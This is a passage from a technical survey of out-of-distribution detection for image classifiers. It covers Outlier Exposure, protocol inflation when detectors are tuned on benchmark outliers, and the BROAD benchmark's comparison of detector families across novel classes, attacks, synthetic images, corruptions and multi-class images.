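| New aircraft models | 0.907 / 0.826 | 0.884 / 0.792 | 0.742 / 0.666 |

Outlier Exposure beat ordinary training only when the training outliers came from Places and the test outliers were new ImageNet classes. With training outliers from YFCC15M, it did worse than ordinary training on every test, by as much as 16 points.

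The lower scores on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R might be acceptable to someone who wants the classifier to recognise a blurry dog rather than flag it, but only if the classifier still gets the dog right. Li and colleagues, in their critique of detection methods, found that Outlier Exposure cut a ResNet-18's accuracy on covariate-shifted inputs by more than 10%. They attribute this to the training, which teaches the network to be uncertain about a very wide range of inputs.

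Wang and colleagues describe the problem as one of scale, but it can occur with ID datasets of any size. Places365 has 1.8 million training photographs, and Outlier Exposure raised its average AUROC by 24 points in the original experiments. The bird collection has only 200 species, split between known and new, and the method lost 9 points on the easy classes when the outliers came from Places. The small and large benchmarks also differ in network, image resolution, outlier collection and type of shift, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of scale. YFCC15M may have done badly partly because web photographs can show ImageNet classes. Unless those photographs are removed, the network is trained to be unsure about classes it should recognize.

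A better explanation is how closely the training outliers resemble the test outliers. Wang and colleagues measured the distance between them in the network's features, using nearest neighbours and a statistical test of whether two samples differ. On both benchmarks, AUROC fell as the distance grew. This correlation comes from a modest number of datasets, but it fits the weak original results for CIFAR-100 and Places365, where the test outliers were much closer to the ID data than most of the training outliers were.

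Shah (2026), in *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, reports a case where a small outlier set was enough to improve detection on other datasets. The ID data were photographs of apple leaves in five classes (healthy and four diseases). With 1,600 training outliers from ImageNet-O, a set of photographs that ImageNet classifiers tend to misjudge, Outlier Exposure raised AUROC from 0.482 to 0.873 on cars and from 0.415 to 0.826 on flowers. An explicit outlier class reached at least 0.999 on cars, textures and flowers, all absent from training. Shah considers this an approximate upper bound because the method had labelled outliers, but Outlier Exposure had the same 1,600 images.

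This seems to contradict the poor result for OD-test's binary classifier, but apple leaves are a very narrow ID set, so a network that learns to recognise close-up photographs of them can reject nearly everything else. A leaf disease missing from training would be a much harder test, but Shah had removed from the collection several rare classes that might have provided one.

### Different images, but not always different types

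In the original experiments, the training and test outliers came from separate datasets, but they were not always different types of shift. For Tiny ImageNet, the training outliers were ImageNet-22K classes and one of the test sets was 800 other ImageNet classes, so the detector had already trained on photographs from the same broad collection. AUROC on that test set rose from 0.728 to 0.979 with Outlier Exposure.

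The tiny web images had a similar problem. Hendrycks and colleagues removed the CIFAR images from them, but the rest still included scenes, as do two of the test sets, Places365 and LSUN. The code repository, *outlier exposure*, offers a later set of 300,000 images without the classes in CIFAR, Places or LSUN. Comparing results from the two outlier sets gives a rough idea of how much the overlap helped.

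| ID data and test outliers | Original outliers, before → after | 300,000 images, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Places365 | 0.878 → 0.962 | 0.908 → 0.973 |
| CIFAR-10, LSUN | 0.891 → 0.976 | 0.955 → 0.990 |
| CIFAR-100, Places365 | 0.742 → 0.865 | 0.736 → 0.745 |
| CIFAR-100, LSUN | 0.707 → 0.834 | 0.782 → 0.737 |

The right-hand column comes from Wang and colleagues, who apparently used the cleaned set for both ID datasets. With CIFAR-10, the method still improved detection of scenes without training on those scene classes, which is good evidence of transfer. With CIFAR-100, the gain on Places365 nearly disappeared and the result on LSUN got worse, while detection of house numbers and textures improved by about 10 points each. The networks and training schedules also differed, so the overlap may not explain the whole change.

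Noise is a cleaner test of a new type of shift, since the training outliers were all real photographs. With Outlier Exposure, AUROC on random black-or-white noise rose from 0.799 to 0.998 for CIFAR-10, but only from 0.620 to 0.651 for Tiny ImageNet. The benefit can therefore extend to a type of shift absent from the training outliers, but not reliably.

Making the training outliers more like the ID data does not fully solve this. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave difficult outliers more weight, detection improved on the hardest test outliers but got slightly worse on noise. Researchers are still studying which outliers to use and what the network should learn from them. *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) fits one set of feature directions to the ID images and another to the outliers, then compares how well each reconstructs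 a new image. The paper describes the outliers as a proxy for OOD data that are unavailable during training, so the detector still depends on how well the outliers represent those data.

### When detection is learnable

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022, extended in 2024) asked when a method that sees only ID data is guaranteed, with enough ID examples, to get close to the lowest error that any rule available to it could achieve. The guarantee has to hold for every combination of ID and OOD data in some family. A necessary condition is that a single rule can do as well as possible on both ID and OOD inputs.

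The earlier two-dimensional example shows how this can fail. The future shift could be A or C, which lie 3 units from the ID centre on opposite sides, and the ID data look the same in either case. No straight boundary works well for both shifts, but a circle around the ID data would, so a richer set of rules can remove this obstacle.

Overlap between ID and OOD data is harder to deal with. The boundary that makes the fewest errors lies 1.5 units from the ID centre if half of all inputs come from A, but about 3.0 units away if only 1 in 100 does. More ID data would not help, because they contain no information about how common outliers will be.

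The negative theorems show that no detector can be guaranteed to work across a whole family of cases, but a detector may still work on the shifts it encounters in practice. The theorems also do not directly cover Outlier Exposure, which trains on outliers. Those outliers reduce the uncertainty only if future shifts resemble them in ways that help detection.

The result also depends on how strict the guarantee is. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* distinguishes uniform learnability, where one amount of data must suffice for every case, from non-uniform learnability, where the amount can depend on the case. Several problems that are not uniformly learnable are non-uniformly learnable, but a developer might not know how much data is enough.

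### When labelled anomalies make detection worse

Training on the wrong outliers can also make a detector worse than training on none. In *Understanding the Effect of Bias in Deep Anomaly Detection*, Ye, Chen and Zheng (2021) treated one class as normal, trained on a single class of labelled anomalies and tested on the other classes. They compared each supervised detector with a version trained only on normal data by recall, the share of anomalies caught at a fixed false positive rate.

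The harm depended on how closely the labelled anomalies resembled the normal data. With tops as the normal class and shirts as the labelled anomalies, recall rose for similar clothes such as pullovers, but stayed the same or fell sharply for dissimilar ones such as boots. In data on radio spectrum misuse, training with one narrowband signal as the labelled anomaly raised recall on that signal and a similar one from almost 0 to over 93%, but recall on two wideband signals fell by more than 50%. When the labelled anomalies were sneakers, which look very different from tops, recall rose to at least 0.8 on sneakers, sandals, boots and bags, and changed little on the other classes.

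Training on shirts and sneakers together helped with most classes, but recall on trousers fell in all three mixtures that Ye and colleagues tried. So adding variety reduced the harm but did not remove it. Two classes are far fewer than the thousands in Outlier Exposure, so a much broader set might still prevent the harm.

In one example from *Reimagining Anomalies* (2024), the normal data were red digits of any kind and the digit one in any colour. A classifier trained with only blue anomalies learned to flag blue and failed on anomalies in other colours. The paper recommends Outlier Exposure, among other methods, as less prone to this bias.

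The theorem by Ye and colleagues gives the number of validation examples needed to estimate the difference in recall between two detectors, but it does not predict when such harm will occur. The required number grows roughly with the inverse square of the anomalies' share of the data, so the estimate needs about 400 times as many examples if anomalies make up 1% of the validation data instead of 20%. The theorem also assumes that the validation anomalies are a fair sample of those the detector will face, and a developer preparing for unforeseen shifts does not have such a sample.

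## Image detectors tuned on outliers: novelty or dataset identity

Researchers who tune a shift detector for an image classifier usually take their outliers from a benchmark. The tuned detector may have learned what unfamiliar images have in common, or it may only recognise the datasets in the benchmark. Lee and Kang tested this by fitting the same detectors with and without the dataset used for testing. When they withheld that dataset, fitting on outliers still helped on one of their two benchmarks, though far less than when the dataset was included. On the other benchmark, the most flexible detectors did worse than one that was not fitted on outliers.

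### Tuning on a benchmark's validation outliers

OpenOOD, the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, reserves a small set of outliers for choosing a detector's settings. For ImageNet, these are the 1,763 OpenImage-O images mentioned earlier. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they are 1,000 images from 20 classes of Tiny ImageNet, and the other Tiny ImageNet classes serve as a test set. OpenOOD's software can try a detector's possible settings, keep the one with the highest AUROC on the validation images, and use it for every test set.

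This is still common practice. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes the same procedure, with 1,000 ID images for tuning on CIFAR and 5,000 on ImageNet. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, use it to set a single constant. Their detector starts from the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average and adds a second clue. The features of an ID image usually lie close to one class average and far from all the others, so its distances to the classes vary a lot. An OOD image has no class that is especially close, so its distances vary less. The score is

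distance to the nearest class − α × variance of the distances to all classes

and a high value is suspicious. Kim and Yoon chose α on OpenOOD's validation set, separately for each network, and got 0.05, 0.1 and 0.07 for three ImageNet classifiers. The choice matters somewhat. For the first of these, a ResNet-50, raising α to 0.2 lowered the validation AUROC from 92.75 to 89.30. (These AUROC figures and those below are on the scale where chance is 50.)

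### Fitting with and without the test dataset

Lee and Kang divide the ID evaluation images into two halves, and do the same with every OOD dataset. To score a method on Textures, for example, they fit it twice:

- In the "within" protocol, they fit it on the first half of the ID images and the first half of Textures.
- In the "hold-out" protocol, they fit it on the same ID images and the first halves of all the other OOD datasets, with nothing from Textures.

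They then test both versions on the second half of the ID images and the second half of Textures. They define inflation as the within score minus the hold-out score, averaged over the OOD datasets. It is a protocol gap with the ID images and the test images held fixed.

The within fit also uses only one OOD dataset, while the hold-out fit uses four or five. Some of the inflation could come from fitting several datasets at once, since adding shift B to the fitting data in the earlier two-dimensional example lowered the probe's score on A. But the gap was even larger when Lee and Kang used only one other dataset for the hold-out fit.

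All the detectors work on top of a trained classifier, called the backbone, which stays unchanged. For ImageNet, Lee and Kang used 11 public backbones, from older convolutional networks such as ResNet-18 to transformers such as ViT and Swin, and five OOD datasets. For CIFAR-100, they trained six architectures themselves, three times each, and used six OOD datasets.

They also needed a baseline with nothing tuned on outliers. Their VarRatio takes the two quantities in Kim and Yoon's score and divides one by the other:

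log(distance to the nearest class) − log(variance of the distances to all classes)

VarRatio has no constant to choose. It is also a strong baseline, which matters because a weak one would make every fitted detector look good. On both benchmarks, its average AUROC was higher than that of ten other detectors that need no OOD data, even though Lee and Kang gave four of the ten an advantage by setting their constants on the test outliers.

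Lee and Kang then compared VarRatio with a sequence of increasingly flexible fits. The simplest sets only α. The next are linear classifiers on up to 13 summary numbers, which they call channels, such as the distance to the nearest class or the margin between the classifier's two largest outputs. These are followed by a small neural network on the same 13 channels. The last two are a linear classifier and a network on all the backbone's features, typically around 1,000, whitened to have equal variance and no correlation.

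### How much of the gain survived

The table gives the average AUROC over backbones and OOD datasets.

| What is fitted on outliers | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, withheld | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, α | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| Linear, 2 channels | 89.22 | 88.47 | 81.30 | 79.32 |
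| Linear, 8 channels | 91.69 | 90.04 | 84.93 | 80.46 |
| Linear, 13 channels | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| Network, 13 channels | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| Linear, all features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |
| Network, all features | 99.08 | 91.41 | 94.21 | 74.54 |

On ImageNet, the linear fit on all features seems to improve on VarRatio by 9.78 points, but the gain falls to 2.52 points when the test dataset is withheld. This smaller gain occurred on all 11 backbones. On CIFAR-100, the same kind of fit seems to gain 13.67 points but loses 6.14 when the test dataset is withheld. No fit on CIFAR-100 beat VarRatio on average under that condition, so VarRatio would have been the better choice there for someone who expected new kinds of outliers.

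Lee and Kang don't isolate the reason for this difference between the benchmarks. One plausible reason is that the CIFAR-100 outliers have less in common with each other. They include handwritten digits, house numbers, textures, scenes and everyday objects, whereas the ImageNet outliers are all photographs, mostly of unfamiliar objects, plants and animals. On CIFAR-100, the directions in which the outlier datasets differ from the ID images were also less well aligned. But the benchmarks also use different backbones and ID images, which could also contribute to the difference.

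The loss looks worse at a fixed threshold. With a threshold that lets 95% of ID images through, the linear fit on all features appears to miss 5% of ImageNet outliers, but it misses 35% when their dataset is withheld. VarRatio misses 42%. On CIFAR-100, the linear fit's miss rate rises from 26% to 80%, compared with 73% for VarRatio, so a developer who relied on the within score would overestimate how many outliers the detector catches.

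No single dataset is responsible for the inflation. For the linear fit on all features, it ranges from 2.76 points on OpenImage-O to 15.13 on SSB-hard, a large set of photographs in classes close to ImageNet's own. SSB-hard contains more than half of all the ImageNet outliers, so withholding it leaves less than half for fitting, which may explain part of its high figure.

### Why one tuned constant held up

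The way researchers normally use OpenOOD fared better, with essentially no inflation. Lee and Kang also chose α on images from the dataset that OpenOOD designates for validation, then used that value on every test set. The average AUROC was 89.40 on ImageNet and 80.74 on CIFAR-100, compared with 89.41 and 80.73 when they chose α on every test set except the one being scored.

The test setup partly explains this. OpenImage-O is only one of the five ImageNet test sets, and Tiny ImageNet is only one of the six for CIFAR-100. For the others, the designated set is a different dataset, so the "reported" score was already mostly a held-out score. Tuning a single constant also captures little about a particular dataset, because it only changes the balance between two numbers, neither of which depends on which class the image resembles. Even choosing α on images from the dataset being tested, as in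 the second row of the table, inflated the scores by only 0.52 and 1.53 points.

The constant didn't help much either. With α chosen on the designated set, the score was about 0.3 points above VarRatio on ImageNet and 0.1 below it on CIFAR-100. Kim and Yoon found something similar on a ResNet-50, where a ratio without α scored 88.40 and the tuned version scored 88.24. An α tuned for one network may also not suit another. The best values for two ResNet-50 backbones that differ only in their training were 0.0761 and 0.0073.

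Even when a detector has only one constant to tune, its performance can depend heavily on the outliers used for tuning. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, compared several sources of tuning data on OpenOOD's benchmarks. One of their detectors measures distance to the k nearest training images in a network's features, so its only setting is k. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, the detector scored 63.79 on iNaturalist, a set of plant photographs, when they chose k using images of random noise, and 85.99 when they used photographs from omitted ImageNet classes. Lee and Kang tested one constant in one score, with photographs as the validation outliers, and their result probably depends on all three choices.

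Detectors with more settings can be even more sensitive to the choice of tuning data. Mondal and colleagues tested a detector with seven settings, which reshapes the network's activations before scoring them. In the CIFAR-100 experiments, its AUROC on handwritten digits was 51.75, barely above chance, after tuning on noise and 78.71 after tuning on omitted classes. They also found that the ranking of detectors can change with the tuning set, even among commonly used outlier sets.

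To replace outside outliers, they propose training extra copies of the classifier, each without a random selection of the ID classes, and using the missing classes as simulated outliers. They then apply the detector settings that work best on average to the original classifier. Compared with tuning on OpenOOD's validation set, this lowered performance on the more distant ImageNet outliers by at most about 1 point for three detectors with one setting each, and about 3 points for the two with three and seven settings. OpenImage-O supplies both the validation images and one of those distant test sets, so some of the 3-point gap may come from dataset identity.

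Lee and Kang tried the same substitute for choosing α on CIFAR-100. The result scored below VarRatio, and the chosen α varied about tenfold depending on which classes they left out. The method uses no outside outliers, but an α that suits one missing class can apparently be a poor choice for another.

### Class identity and parameter count

Inflation grows along the sequence in the table, but each step changes several things. A linear classifier on all features has more parameters than one on 13 channels, and it also receives different information. Lee and Kang ran two controls to find out which difference matters.

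The first uses the list of distances from an image to every class average. It compares a linear classifier fitted on the list in its original order with one fitted on the list sorted from smallest to largest. Both classifiers use the same distances and have the same number of parameters, but only the unsorted list shows which class each distance belongs to.

Suppose a classifier is trained on cats, dogs and trucks, and its features place a fox at distances 9, 5 and 14 from the three class averages and a bus at 14, 9 and 5. A detector fitted on foxes with the unsorted distances could learn to treat being moderately close to "dog" as suspicious, which wouldn't help it detect buses. Sorting the distances gives 5, 9, 14 for both images, so anything the detector learns from the fox also applies to the bus.

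| Linear fit on all class distances | ImageNet, within | ImageNet, withheld | CIFAR-100, within | CIFAR-100, withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorted | 92.05 | 88.94 | 86.85 | 80.02 |
| Unsorted | 98.44 | 90.11 | 92.95 | 76.12 |

On ImageNet, inflation was 3.11 points with sorted distances and 8.33 with unsorted ones. On CIFAR-100, it was 6.83 and 16.83, respectively. The unsorted version had the larger inflation on all 17 backbones. Each OOD dataset seems to lie near different ID classes, so a detector that can tell the classes apart can learn to recognize the dataset by the classes it lies near.

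The second control compares the 13 channels with 13 random views, each a random weighted sum of the features, so both linear fits again have 13 parameters. Unlike the channels, the random views can depend on which class an image is near. On ImageNet, the inflation was 1.94 points for the channels and 10.92 for the random views. On CIFAR-100, it was 4.80 and 20.41.

This comparison is less clean than the sorting one because researchers designed the channels to detect outliers but did not design the random views for any purpose. The random views are very poor detectors, with a held-out AUROC of 58.44 on ImageNet. Lee and Kang use a matched pair on CIFAR-100 to argue that poor detection alone does not explain larger gaps. A fit on only four directions of the sorted list and a fit on the whole unsorted list had held-out scores within 0.02 points of each other, but their inflation was 4.14 and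 16.83, respectively.

Parameter count mattered much less. Lee and Kang kept the 13 channels on ImageNet and replaced the linear classifier with progressively larger networks, going from 13 parameters to about 540,000. The within score rose from 92.09 to 93.36, while the held-out score fell from 90.15 to 89.81. This increase in parameters added 1.61 points of inflation, whereas revealing which class was which, with 13 parameters throughout, added 9.18. In the fits on all features, replacing the linear classifier with a network also changed the inflation by less than half a point on both benchmarks. This suggests that the small effect of parameter count isn't only due to the 13 channels containing little dataset-specific information for a large network to find.

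This changes the explanation that Shafaei and colleagues gave for OD-test, in which models overfit when they learn to separate the source images from one set of outliers. An overfitted model has normally learned quirks of its training examples and does badly on fresh ones, but the within score of 98.91 on fresh images rules that out here. The detector has learned something true about the dataset that does not apply to other datasets. Shafaei and colleagues were right that more freedom to fit the outliers makes the score more misleading, but the freedom that matters most is the choice of what the detector can use as input.

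A detector with large inflation can still be a good choice. On ImageNet, the unsorted distances gave a better held-out score than the sorted ones, 90.11 against 88.94, despite their much larger inflation. The fits on all features had the largest inflation in the main table and also the best held-out scores. Inflation measures how misleading the ordinary score is, so someone choosing a detector should compare the held-out scores.

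### Length and angle

We can derive the size of the gap for a linear detector. Assume that the features of ID and OOD images form clouds of the same shape, and rescale them so that both clouds have standard deviation 1 in every direction. Let Δ be the displacement from the centre of the ID cloud to the centre of the withheld dataset, and let M be the mean displacement of the other OOD datasets, weighted by number of images. The detector scores an image by its position along a unit vector u. For the withheld dataset, the separation between the average ID and OOD scores, in standard deviations, is d′ = u · Δ.

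1. If the fit includes the withheld dataset and nothing else, the best direction points along Δ. Then d′ = ‖Δ‖, the full length of the displacement.
2. If the fit uses only the other datasets, the best direction points along M. Then d′ = ‖Δ‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between Δ and M.
3. The gap is the difference, ‖Δ‖ (1 − cos θ).

The gap is therefore large when the withheld dataset lies far from the ID images in a direction that the other datasets don't share. If the withheld dataset lies in exactly the same direction as the mean of the others, there is no gap, whatever the distance. The AUROC is Φ(d′/√2).

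Lee and Kang report the average length and cosine for the second control on ImageNet. Putting these averages into the formula shows how the channels can have a longer displacement but a smaller gap.

| | 13 channels | 13 random views |
|---|---|---|
| Length of displacement | 1.61 | 0.55 |
| Cosine of the angle | 0.891 | 0.403 |
| d′ with the dataset included | 1.61 | 0.55 |
| d′ with it withheld | 1.43 | 0.22 |
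| Gap from the formula | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| Measured gap | 0.17 | 0.41 |

The outliers are almost three times as far from the ID images in the channels as in the random views, so the channels detect them better. The channels also keep 89% of their separation when the dataset is withheld, while the random views keep only 40% of theirs. The formula's values correspond to a drop in AUROC from 87.3 to 84.5 for the channels and from 65.1 to 56.2 for the random views. These figures are only illustrative, because the average of a product is generally not the product of the averages. The measured AUROC fell from 92.09 to 90.15 for the channels and from 69.35 to 58.44 for the random views.

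Sorting the distances works by changing the angle. Two datasets near different ID classes can have displacements in very different directions, but if they relate to their nearest classes in the same way, sorting gives them the same numbers. Across all the inputs Lee and Kang tried on ImageNet, the cosine averaged 0.910 for those that hide the class and 0.418 for those that reveal it. Using more directions mostly affects the length, which is why wider fits have larger gaps.

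The formula also shows that AUROC understates the gap for the strongest fits. As Lee and Kang increased the number of random views on ImageNet, inflation in AUROC peaked at 17.37 points with 128 views, then fell to 7.26 with the full set of features. It fell because the within score was already close to 100 and could hardly rise, while the held-out score could still rise. Measured in d′, the gap kept growing, from 0.97 to 1.44.

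Across 274 combinations of backbone and input on ImageNet, the gap predicted by the formula and the measured gap had a rank correlation of 0.973. This agreement is not too surprising, because for a linear detector the formula nearly restates the gap. It mainly confirms that the assumption about the clouds is adequate. In some cases the measured gap was three quarters of the predicted gap, and in others it was five thirds.

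Lee and Kang point out that both factors come from the fitting data, so a developer can estimate the inflation without a separate hold-out run. But the developer still needs images from the "withheld" dataset to find its displacement. The formula can show that a detector depends on which known dataset it was fitted on, but it can't give the loss on a shift that nobody has collected images of.

### More datasets for fitting

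Lee and Kang also varied how many other OOD datasets the hold-out fit could use. The table gives the AUROC on the withheld dataset for the sorted and unsorted distances.

| Datasets used for fitting | ImageNet, sorted | ImageNet, unsorted | CIFAR-100, sorted | CIFAR-100, unsorted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.27 | 84.80 | 76.40 | 67.02 |
| 2 | 88.72 | 87.90 | 78.37 | 70.56 |
| 3 | 88.85 | 89.34 | 79.27 | 72.93 |
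| 4 | 88.94 | 90.11 | 79.73 | 74.59 |
| 5 | – | – | 80.02 | 76.12 |

Scores in every column rise through the last row, and they rise faster in the unsorted columns. On ImageNet, hiding the class gave a better held-out score with one or two fitting datasets, but revealing it was better with three or four. Revealing the class may therefore be worthwhile once the outliers are varied enough. On CIFAR-100, even five datasets were too few for this. This fits the Outlier Exposure results, where variety mattered more than the number of images.

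Lee and Kang are less hopeful about adding datasets. The average cosine for the unsorted distances rose only from 0.355 to 0.439 on ImageNet and from 0.240 to 0.321 on CIFAR-100, so most of each displacement was still in a direction the other datasets did not share. They conclude that more datasets of the same kind would not fix this, though their benchmarks are too small to show what dozens of datasets would do.

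The paper lists other limits. It tests only linear classifiers and one kind of network, and the formula applies to the networks only by analogy. Results on the two benchmarks differ on whether fitting on outliers helps, so a third would be valuable. Each public ImageNet backbone comes from a single training run, so only the CIFAR-100 results show how much chance in training matters.

The CIFAR-100 outliers include both handwritten digits and house numbers, so withholding either one still left digits in the fitting data. The unsorted distances gained no visible advantage from this. Their inflation was 18.79 points on handwritten digits and 20.01 on house numbers, both above the average of 17.83 for the six datasets. A network trained on other things can evidently represent two collections of digits quite differently. As in OD-test, the outliers include no blurred or restyled pictures of familiar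 classes, so the experiments don't show how a detector fitted on new classes would handle a covariate shift.

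## Detector families compared across several types of shift

The detectors discussed so far mostly had to recognise new content. In use, they may also encounter blurred photographs, computer-generated pictures or deliberate attacks on the classifier. *Expecting The Unexpected* (Guille-Escuret, Noël and colleagues, 2023) introduces BROAD, a benchmark that tests the same detectors on five types of shift. None of the detectors did well on all five, and many of their failures can be explained by what they measure.

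### The five types of shift in BROAD

The ID data in BROAD are ImageNet photographs. Guille-Escuret and colleagues ran every detector on two ImageNet classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer (ViT). The twelve OOD datasets are:

- Novel classes: iNaturalist, ImageNet-O and OpenImage-O.
- Adversarial attacks: ImageNet photographs with small pixel changes calculated to make a classifier wrong, using two attack methods, PGD and AutoAttack. The researchers aimed each attack at one network and then tested the detectors on both.
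- Synthetic images: pictures of ImageNet classes generated by BigGAN and by Stable Diffusion.
- Corruptions: blur, noise, snow and extra brightness, all at the highest of five strengths.
- Multi-class images: 2,000 photographs from the COCO collection that each show at least two ImageNet classes prominently.

Multi-class images are unusual because every object in them is familiar, but no single label is right. A detector might also flag them only because COCO photographs look different from ImageNet ones. To check this, the researchers collected another 2,000 COCO photographs, each containing only one of the classes. Most detectors scored close to chance on these, so they were detecting the mixture of classes in the multi-class images.

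Guille-Escuret and colleagues compared 17 scores and fitted none of them on OOD examples. The table gives the AUROC for some of them, with the ViT result first and the ResNet-50 result second.

| Score | Novel classes | Attacks | Synthetic | Corruptions | Multi-class | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.91 / 0.67 | 0.58 / 0.61 | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.79 / 0.87 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.73 / 0.68 |
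| Energy | 0.96 / 0.74 | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.84 / 0.91 | 0.71 / 0.62 | 0.75 / 0.69 |
| Mahalanobis, last layer | 0.97 / 0.72 | 0.75 / 0.69 | 0.69 / 0.55 | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.63 / 0.39 | 0.78 / 0.62 |
| Mahalanobis, all layers | 0.89 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.71 | 0.72 / 0.61 | 0.96 / 0.89 | 0.26 / 0.30 | 0.74 / 0.65 |
| SHE | 0.91 / 0.77 | 0.72 / 0.68 | 0.67 / 0.64 | 0.82 / 0.90 | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.75 / 0.72 |
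| ViM | 0.96 / 0.82 | 0.57 / 0.63 | 0.61 / 0.53 | 0.80 / 0.87 | 0.68 / 0.49 | 0.72 / 0.67 |
| GradNorm | 0.91 / 0.76 | 0.65 / 0.57 | 0.72 / 0.66 | 0.85 / 0.89 | 0.70 / 0.54 | 0.77 / 0.68 |
| Ensemble | 0.95 / 0.80 | 0.83 / 0.75 | 0.78 / 0.62 | 0.93 / 0.91 | 0.73 / 0.61 | 0.84 / 0.74 |

### What each family measures

The main detector families differ in which part of the classifier they use. Let z be the features in the classifier's last hidden layer, ℓ_k the classifier's output for class k before softmax, p_k the resulting probability and K the number of classes. For each score below, a high value suggests that the input is out of distribution.

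| Family | Example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Maximum softmax probability | −max p_k |
| Confidence | Energy | −log Σ e^(ℓ_k) |
| Distance and density | Mahalanobis distance | the smallest (z − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c) over all classes c |
| Reconstruction | Residual | the length of (z − μ) − P(z − μ) |
| Gradient | GradNorm | −‖z‖₁ · Σ \|p_k − 1/K\| |

Here μ_c is the average feature vector of class c, μ is the average over all ID images, Σ is the covariance of the features around their class averages, and P projects onto the main directions in which ID features vary.

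**Confidence scores** detect inputs that are hard for the classifier to label. They suit multi-class images because the probability is split between the two classes. On these images, the maximum softmax probability had the highest AUROC of the 17 scores with the ResNet-50 and nearly the highest with the ViT.

Detectors based on the classifier's outputs miss inputs that the classifier labels confidently. PGD changes the pixels in many small steps, each chosen to increase the classifier's error. When aimed at the ViT, it cut accuracy from 85% to below 1%, and the AUROC of the maximum softmax probability was 0.27 because the classifier was usually more confident about the attacked images than about ordinary ones. The averages in the table don't show this because they include attacks aimed at the other network, which did less damage. BigGAN pictures cause a milder version of the problem. The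 ResNet-50 recognised the intended class in 89% of them, compared with 74% of real photographs, and the energy score had an AUROC of only 0.42.

Confidence scores also detect corruption best when it reduces accuracy most. Energy scored 0.98 on noise, which reduced the ResNet-50's accuracy to 6%, and 0.76 on extra brightness, which left accuracy at 56%. A classifier whose accuracy was unaffected by brightness might show no change in confidence.

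**Distance and density scores** detect inputs whose features are far from the training features or improbable under a model of those features. Mahalanobis distance does both, since it amounts to modelling each class as a Gaussian. SHE is a simpler method that compares an input's features with a stored average for the predicted class. On the ViT, last-layer Mahalanobis distance scored 0.79 on the PGD attack that the confidence scores failed on. Averaging the distance over all layers worked even better on corruptions, probably because early layers still respond to noise and brightness, while training makes later layers insensitive to them.

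The all-layer average failed badly on multi-class images, with an AUROC of 0.26 on the ViT. Familiar objects could explain an AUROC near 0.5, but not one so far below it. Distance scores can also miss a shift that does not change the classifier's features, or that moves them closer to a class average.

**Reconstruction scores** rebuild the features from the main directions of in-distribution variation and measure what is left over (the residual), so they can miss shifts along those directions. BROAD includes no pure reconstruction score, but it does include ViM, which combines a residual with the classifier's outputs. ViM was the best single score for novel classes on the ResNet-50, but it scored only 0.32 on BigGAN images.

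**Gradient scores** measure how strongly an input would push the network's weights during training. GradNorm computes this from the gap between the network's prediction and a uniform one. For the last layer, this reduces to the size of the features times the prediction's distance from uniform. ID images tend to have larger features and more confident predictions, so a small product suggests that an input is OOD. PGD can make both factors large, and it lowered GradNorm to 0.16 on the ResNet-50.

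Results can also vary a lot within one type of shift. On the ResNet-50, GradNorm was the best single score for BigGAN pictures, at 0.76, but reached only 0.55 on Stable Diffusion pictures. Energy showed the opposite pattern, with 0.42 on BigGAN and 0.73 on Stable Diffusion.

### An ensemble fitted without outliers

Since different scores miss different shifts, Guille-Escuret and colleagues combined them. They computed eight scores for each image and treated the results as a point in eight dimensions. They fitted a mixture of ten Gaussians to the points from ID images. The detector flags an image if its point has low density under the mixture. This can catch an unusual combination of scores even if each score is normal by itself. It can also catch a score that is unusual in the direction normally associated with ID images, such as the excessive confidence that PGD produces.

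The ensemble used no OOD images at any stage. The researchers held out 45,000 ImageNet photographs from classifier training and fitted the mixture on the ones the classifier labeled correctly. They looked for eight scores that were not strongly correlated on ID photographs. When two scores were strongly correlated, they preferred the one that better predicted the classifier's mistakes on ID photographs. They chose the number of mixture components by the same criterion.

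All five types were therefore unseen when the ensemble was fitted, so its results count as generalisation to unseen types. But this differs from fitting a detector on some shifts and testing it on others, because the ensemble learned nothing from one shift that it could apply to another. It therefore has no protocol gap to measure. Novel classes were also not entirely new to its components, since researchers had designed most of the eight scores to detect them and had tuned the default settings of one, ODIN, for the same purpose.

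The other four types are a cleaner test. On the ViT, the ensemble beat every single score on synthetic and multi-class images, and came within about 0.03 of the best on attacks and corruptions. On the ResNet-50, it was best only on attacks. Averaged over all five types, the ensemble scored 0.844 on the ViT, compared with 0.776 for the best single score. The gain was much smaller on the ResNet-50, 0.739 against 0.719 for SHE. The paper's text gives a gain of 4.04 points for the ResNet-50, but that is the margin over ReAct, the third-best single score.

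The full ensemble takes 10 to 14 times as long to run as the classifier alone. A version with five fast scores adds only about 20 to 25% to the classifier's running time and averaged 0.827 on the ViT, so most of the ensemble's benefit on that model does not require the slower scores.

### How rankings change with the network and the distance

Last-layer Mahalanobis distance had the best average of the 17 scores on the ViT and the third worst on the ResNet-50. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier studied such changes in rank more systematically in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025, revised May 2026). They compared 20 scores on four ID datasets of small images, using a VGG-13 convolutional network trained from scratch and a fine-tuned ViT. For each ID dataset, they used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to sort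 six OOD datasets into near, mid and far groups.

Their main measure, AUGRC, is the average risk of accepting a wrong answer or an OOD input as the cutoff varies. They then used statistical tests to find groups of scores that tied for best.

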